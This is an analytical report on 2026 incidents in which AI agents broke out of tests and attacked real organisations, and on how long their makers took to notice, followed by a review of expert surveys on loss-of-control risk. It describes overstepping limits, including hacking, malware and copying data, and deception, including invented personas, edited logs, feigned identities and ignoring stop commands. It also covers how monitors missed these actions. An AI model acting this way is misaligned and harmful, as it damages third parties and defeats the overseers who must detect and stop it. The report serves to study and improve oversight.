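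These problems matter most for the rarest findings. The figure of three to six agents comes from an AI search, and a similar search for faked records missed at least one case that the researchers knew about. The true number could well be higher, but it would have to be much higher to show that the agents often thought of asking for help. The totals for agents and messages are more reliable, because Wijk and colleagues could trace messages on the board back to the agents that wrote them.

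Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the attack on OpenAI's own systems probably revealed more about how serious the problem was. The limited scope is an even bigger obstacle to judging whether makers notice trouble in time, because it excluded the first signs, the final alert and everything staff decided in between. Independent researchers have studied what the agents did, but they have not been able to check OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

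Heidy Khlaaf rejected the idea that trade secrets make such limits necessary. She pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that build those also have secrets to protect. The comparison seems fair, except that inspectors in those industries have the law behind them, while Wijk and colleagues were there by invitation. They acknowledge in their report that they depend on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say they still stand by their conclusions.

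### The last warning, or a test without safeguards

Cotra's personal view is much more alarming. She considers the incident a major warning, and possibly the last one. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately to steal the answers. She wrote that what she found felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier.

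"Halfway" is hard to evaluate, since nobody has a scale for this. Her reasoning is that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's products.

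This scenario has many steps, and the evidence from July mainly concerns the first. It shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without instructions and persist for days. But the agents put little effort into hiding from people. They faked a few log entries, which is far less than concealing the work of hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues looked for concealment on a scale between these two and did not find it.

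Cotra's point about warnings is stronger. If agents tried as hard to fool people as these did to fool a scorer, they would leave fewer signs, and OpenAI was slow to understand even the obvious ones. A company could also keep a future incident quiet. But this was not necessarily the last warning. Weaker or clumsier agents may keep getting caught for some time, as Goertzel would expect, and each case gives makers another chance to learn.

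OpenAI draws a more reassuring conclusion. It describes the incident as an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents, in a test without the protections its customers get. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. An AI reviewer used in one of those products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

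These results are a good reason to think an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to do the same thing. They are less reassuring about the company's own research, where OpenAI turns safeguards off to find out what its newest and least familiar models can do. OpenAI also ran these checks after it had studied the incident in detail, and a monitor that recognises this attack might miss a different one.

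An alert might not have helped, since staff had already received one alert two weeks before the break-in and another six days before it. A more promising change is OpenAI's new rule that it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a serious breach is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a good reason to let the test continue on 27 June, when they could do so because they saw no need to stop it. The rule will probably interrupt some harmless tests, and it will work only if OpenAI accepts those interruptions even when a deadline is close.

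### Brooks's attentive makers

The incident is clear evidence against Brooks's assurance that AI would not surprise its makers. OpenAI's agents developed behaviors that the company had not chosen, and OpenAI understood how serious these behaviors were only after they had caused trouble at another company.

OpenAI did choose some of the traits involved, which is also awkward for Brooks. The company wanted a model that would persist with hard problems and work well with others, and both traits are useful in a product. Combined with impossible tasks and a shared server, they produced hundreds of agents that would not give up and helped one another to cheat. This could happen without anyone wanting it because it came with traits that OpenAI wanted.

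OpenAI's staff watched, investigated and made repairs, so inattention alone does not explain what happened. The single careful maker Brooks imagined, knowing everything OpenAI's employees knew by 5 July, would very likely have kept the tests closed, but the people who decided to restart them did not know enough of it.

Hugging Face did far better, shutting the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first broke in. Its task was easier because nobody was supposed to be hacking its servers, and it had its own property to protect. This fits Brown and Duguid's point about surroundings. Hugging Face was also lucky that early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI stopped them on purpose.

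People were able to stop the agents. Hugging Face locked them out by cancelling credentials, and OpenAI shut down the tests on the day it took an alert seriously. The agents copied private code and data, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and both companies recovered. The case supports Brooks fairly well on whether makers can still act once they understand what is happening.

We also can't tell from one incident how often makers miss such behavior. OpenAI's staff may have noticed and corrected dozens of other odd behaviors in the same months without telling anyone, or missed some that did no visible harm. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who wants mandatory reporting, told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies still decide whether to report incidents.

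## Other incidents of 2026 and how long they went unseen

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents, and it found three break-ins within a day. More cases followed from Google, Meta, OpenAI and a British government laboratory, so there are now other detection delays to compare with the 72 days in the Hugging Face case.

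All dates in the table are from 2026. Where only the month is known, the delay is shown as a range. The dates for Google and the Medicare portal are less certain than those from Anthropic and the British laboratory, which both published detailed accounts.

| Case | Began | Recognised | Who noticed first | Known harm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | Break-ins at outside organisations, no details given | 6 to 8 months |
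| Anthropic: three other models | April for the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, harmful software run on 15 systems | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Google: Gemini | May | Unknown, confirmed in September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, at most 5 months |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Unknown | Unknown | 6 to 11 weeks |
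| UK AI Security Institute: mainly Claude Mythos 5 | 25 July | 28 July | The institute's security monitoring, or possibly a software maintainer | None found | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki and other sites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Agents took over the sites | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently Meta | Unauthorised access, no details given | Unknown |

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

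Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that happened during hacking tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

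When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, it attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 put malware on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was up. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

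At least one of these cases dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for 85 to 114 days. A review of 141,006 test runs found it in two days. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the transcripts more carefully.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and they had not detected anything either. Hugging Face's quick response in July suggested that outsiders might raise the alarm when a system's makers do not, but these two cases are evidence against relying on that. The public software site's automatic security removed the harmful file, which limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic.

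Anthropic's first review missed a break-in from January. To publish quickly, the company had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a whole set of tests that had also been online. Staff found that set, and the break-in, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic announced the incident on 9 September, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

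Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a scan. If it caught only 70% of such incidents, and its misses were independent, it would still find all four about a quarter of the time:

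0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

### A second look at the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

Anthropic had changed its mind after experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points during the attack and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the transcript, were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic describes two problems. One is biased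 reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most new runs when researchers restarted it from the same transcript. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

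Anthropic therefore saw the break-ins on 24 July but changed its explanation of them at some point in the next 47 days. A company that fixed only the internet connection in July would not have changed the models' behaviour.

Automatic monitors can make the same mistake when they rely on the model's own account of the situation. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The company's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

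Tests before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their rate in a real situation could be quite different.

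### Escaped, left online or let online

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by working around the restrictions on them. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws this distinction between the company's tests and AISI's.

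Anthropic's models arguably did not escape from anything. Checking a network setting could have prevented all four cases, and counting them as escapes exaggerates how often AI systems defeat security measures. But the open connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real.

The difference may also affect how soon people notice. An agent that breaks through a barrier can set off an alarm in the process, as OpenAI's agents did in June. A model that is already online has no barrier to break, which may be one reason Anthropic's cases went unseen for longer.

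### Three days in London

AISI found its own case much sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its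 clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went undetected for up to three days.

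AISI did better mainly because it was watching outgoing traffic. Hacking is normal in a hacking test, so signs of it are easy to dismiss, and OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed them on 27 June. A research system has much less reason to send data through an anonymity network, so an alert about that is harder to dismiss. Watching traffic also takes less work than reading thousands of transcripts for something rare. Anthropic's models had been reaching outside organisations for months, and a similar check on their traffic might well have revealed it.

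Luck played some part in the detection too. The agent used the anonymity network to get round a restriction on another site, and might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had not needed to. The alert also came a week after OpenAI's announcement, when staff had a fresh reason to take it seriously. It came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI is now building such monitoring and checking past tests for behaviour it missed, so it may find incidents that went unseen for more than three days.

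Long delays in detection are therefore avoidable, at least when agents leave obvious traces. But three days may be too long if the harm occurs quickly. The software that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's test was online for only an hour, and 15 systems had already run it.

### Reports from ordinary users

The well-documented cases in the table all happened in tests, usually with some safeguards switched off. To find out what happens in ordinary use, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched for conversations that users had posted on the social network X. In *Scheming in the wild*, they looked for signs of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what people intended. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring instructions.

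The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained certain words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained.

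The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Public interest in AI misbehaviour was also growing, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this increase with two other trends. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3. Growing public interest therefore explains only part of the increase.

This does not show that models became more likely to misbehave. Companies released several new agents during those months, and people gave them more work. If the number of tasks rose fivefold, the rate of misbehaviour per task may not have changed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks there were. Users may also have become better at recognising incidents and posting good evidence of them.

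Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which means scheming or something related looked more likely than an ordinary error, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the report somewhat doubtful. Only 30 scored 7 or more. In the highest-scoring incident, rated 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software project and, when a maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

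The scoring also has a weakness that the researchers' checks could not rule out. They tested it on 52 posts, where Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But genuine incidents are rare among 183,420 posts. If Claude wrongly passed only a quarter of one percent of them, that would produce

183,420 × 0.0025 ≈ 459

false reports, about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect such an error rate. However, false reports of this kind should increase only as fast as the posts do, by about 1.7 times, so they would not explain the much steeper rise. Some of the incidents also involved Claude, including the version that did the scoring, and it would be worth repeating the exercise with another company's model.

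Screenshots can be fake, although the scoring was meant to mark down doubtful ones. Users of X are more likely than most people to work in technology, and many workers can't post their employer's conversations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but they can't say by how much. They acknowledge that a model that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

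A few of the reports show how long a user took to notice. One agent failed to start another company's model as requested and pretended to be that model for seven hours. Over several months, the chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Another user noticed immediately but could not stop the agent in time, and it deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. This collection would not include a deception that no user ever noticed.

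### Choosing what to publish

METR's smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went too far and used some deception. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, but an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not have been included.

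Missing cases also distort the average delay. Suppose half of all incidents come to light after one month and the other half after 18 months. The true average is nine and a half months, but at the end of the first year we would know only about the quick ones and would calculate an average of one month. The 2026 cases may also be biased toward long delays, because Anthropic's review uncovered old incidents all at once, while a company that stops an agent within minutes may see no reason to publish anything. We can't tell which bias is larger, so the delays in the table are not an estimate of the usual delay.

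Companies also choose what to disclose. Mint reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour openness even when a case's importance was still unclear.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, that its agents had gone too far on their websites, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, and that Hugging Face was the most serious case found so far. OpenAI said that in some cases its models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked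 ideal restrictions, so the total probably includes both agents that worked round limits and agents that had too few.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had told the public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. The figures of 80 and 100 are not directly comparable, because a single incident can affect many organisations or none. The complaint is one side's account, but if the figure of 80 is right, outsiders had been judging OpenAI's record from an incomplete list of cases.

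Later that week OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, monitoring systems and staff. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI would detect a model that was secretly working against its developers. This could eventually give outsiders a better idea of what OpenAI misses.

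In the same week, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by uncontrolled agents. She has not named the other companies or the banks, and the investigation may not lead to charges, so the table does not yet include it.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when people noticed an incident. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, and the institute recognised the problem three days later but did not announce it until 4 August. OpenAI reportedly learned of the Medicare case, which concerned the portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, sometime in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Of the 84 days between 18 June and that notification, between 10 and 40 passed after OpenAI knew. That part of the delay matters to the people affected, but better monitoring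 would not have shortened it.

The September confirmation sets only an upper limit on how long Google took to notice. KPBS reports that Meta found its systems had hacked into places they should not have, but does not say when. Either company might have noticed within an hour or after several months.

### Why none of these was a takeover

California's complaint uses "lost control" for agents that acted without authorisation in tests. A takeover would require much more, because people would have to try to stop the agents and fail. AISI's staff ended all their runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's models never tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and each worked alone on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no attempt to hide from its staff and no sign of a wider aim. The AISI agent did try to deceive people, but it did so to solve the exercise, and the person it most needed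 to persuade refused.

The models nevertheless did damage without aiming to take over. AISI admits that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's cases are also weak evidence that makers can stop a model in time, because nobody tried to. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and all had ended long before anyone at the company knew something was wrong. The damage stayed limited partly because the models were working only to find the answer to an exercise.

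## What experts believe, and what their answers are worth

AI researchers gave their first organised answer in 2009. The year before, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz, his co-chair Bart Selman, and Tom Mitchell, who had proposed "sanity checks" for robots in 2004.

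The AAAI panel met at Asilomar, partly in reference to the biologists who debated gene splicing there in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt too much on radical outcomes, and suggested telling people how unlikely these were. It gave no probability or date, so nobody can score its judgment.

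The panel's list of nearer hazards has held up better. It imagined malware that could learn and reason about people over a long period and then act in a "potentially secretive manner", and it urged researchers to prepare before anyone tried this. It pictured criminals or hostile governments behind such attacks, not software acting without orders. It also wanted machines that could explain their goals, smoother handovers between automatic and human control, and clear rules on who is liable when an autonomous system does harm. Despite its scepticism, it called for research on verifying how complex systems behave, to minimise unexpected outcomes.

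In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Within five years, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Like Rosalind Picard in 2004, they seem to have been calm earlier because AI could do so little at the time.

### Researchers' answers in numbers

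In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran a large series of surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, or 15% of those invited. The group collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 (about 10%) of 19,874 invitations brought a reply, and that 1,580 people remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake.

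The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when few people change their minds. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would not have reached 10% if a few in every hundred had said 5% instead.

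The answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the least worried quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less and the most worried quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The respondents answered nineteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody knows what they would say now.

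AI Impacts randomly gives each person one of three versions of the extinction question. One asks only about disasters caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median in 2023 was 10%, twice that of the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the pattern resembles the flood example, in which people judged a flood caused by an earthquake likelier than a flood from any cause.

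In 2024 the researchers' median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Those asked instead when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the people who ran the survey do not know why they are 56 years apart. The form of the answer also matters. In an experiment that AI Impacts describes, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts responds that this result has been found only once, and that it is hard to see why someone who meant a millionth would write 5%.

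Self-selection is a more familiar worry. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers to the extinction questions. If every invited researcher who did not answer would have put the risk below 10%, only about 4% of all those invited would put it at 10% or more. If they would all have said 10% or more, the share would be about 96%. There are good reasons to reject both extremes. The invitations did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. But staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws from.

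Self-selection can strongly affect the answers when a sample is chosen less carefully. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question before it began. The organisers also added a condition that AI development would be "unimpeded", so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

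Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers that many people had assumed nobody in AI was worried, and that the results disprove this. She seems right about that. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in their peer-reviewed account of the 2023 edition that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A survey can establish that informed people are worried and divided, but the probabilities they give are guesses, because there are no past cases to count as there are with house fires.

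### Why forecasters and researchers disagree

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did, also estimated the risk of extinction. The typical expert put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The typical superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The organisers had the two groups try to persuade each other for months, with little success.

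The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

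Readers also have to check which question the panel answered. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute asked the panel what share of its members would later say that rapid progress had happened by 2030, but it reported the answer, 23%, as the chance of such progress. It corrected the report after a critic pointed out the mistake.

"Catastrophe" can mean very different things. In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM, a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track finished the survey.

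Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool, think people exaggerate its catastrophic risks, and expect to be able to switch it off. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

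The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of the people familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways to supervise an AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from a single fellowship programme.

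He also ran a small experiment that provides some evidence against his explanation. He gave respondents one of four texts, including an extract from Joy's 2000 essay, and asked for their views before and after reading, which hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result suggests that more reading would not quickly bring the two groups into agreement.

Some of Field's respondents may also have given inconsistent answers. He reports that 42% thought human-surpassing AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of disasters caused by weaker AI, but we can learn little about a person's whole view from whether they agree with one statement.

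### The missing question about noticing

None of these surveys reports an estimate of whether an AI's makers would recognise a loss of control in time. Field's statement about turning AI off, which only 35% agreed with, comes fairly close, but it assumes that somebody has already noticed the AI behaving badly. The AI Impacts question about inability to control AI doesn't separate failing to notice a problem from failing to stop it, because people might fail to control a system that they had watched going wrong for months.

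Only about a fifth of respondents to the 2023 survey thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Makers might do better, because they have tools that users lack. Some of the 2026 forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

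Researchers could easily ask experts whether companies will notice problems with their AI systems, for instance in how many of the next ten serious incidents a company will recognise the problem within a week. Unlike estimates of extinction, the answers could be checked against events within a year or two, provided companies disclosed the incidents.

### Assessments without a number

Two international bodies assessed loss of control in 2026, and neither gave a probability. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It says experts differ widely on how likely this is.

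The United Nations has its own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes one such finding, that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

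Eleven weeks later the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control much more broadly than the February definition, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. OpenAI arguably failed to constrain its agents reliably for weeks, but it regained control within hours of trying. The attack could count as a brief loss of control under this broader definition, though it clearly does not under the February one.

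The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the attack, but is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. In its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A company may therefore reasonably dismiss a strange case that someone who had seen similar cases from five companies would take seriously.

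### Individual estimates and the people who give them

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several researchers published their own estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at "&gt;10% within the next decade". Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These estimates are hard to compare because they differ in more than the percentage.

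| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (median) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 2036 | None stated | More than 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
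| Williams | Extinction | 2029 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Three of the rows say 10% and mean different things. The time limits also make the gap between Hubinger and Williams larger than it looks. If the risk is the same every year, a chance P over n years implies a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

or about 1% for Hubinger's minimum and 33% for Williams. Such details easily get lost. Shendruk, whose essay criticises these numbers for having no data behind them, restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", which would make his warning much more urgent than it was.

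Reporters tend to choose people who give striking estimates. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade, which found them through its own contacts, admits they are not representative. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

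At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build limits into any system that does. His argument has the same structure as Brooks's, and the incidents of 2026 count more against the second claim than the first. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubts about language models but is less willing to trust companies to control AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking them to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

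Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. A company that warns its product might end the world sounds important to investors and recruits, but the warning also invites regulation. LeCun left Meta to found a company developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if language models turn out to be a dead end. Nonprofits that study extinction need donors who worry about it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that the fear inside AI companies is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down in public. If he is right, commercial interest sometimes leads people to understate their fears. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.
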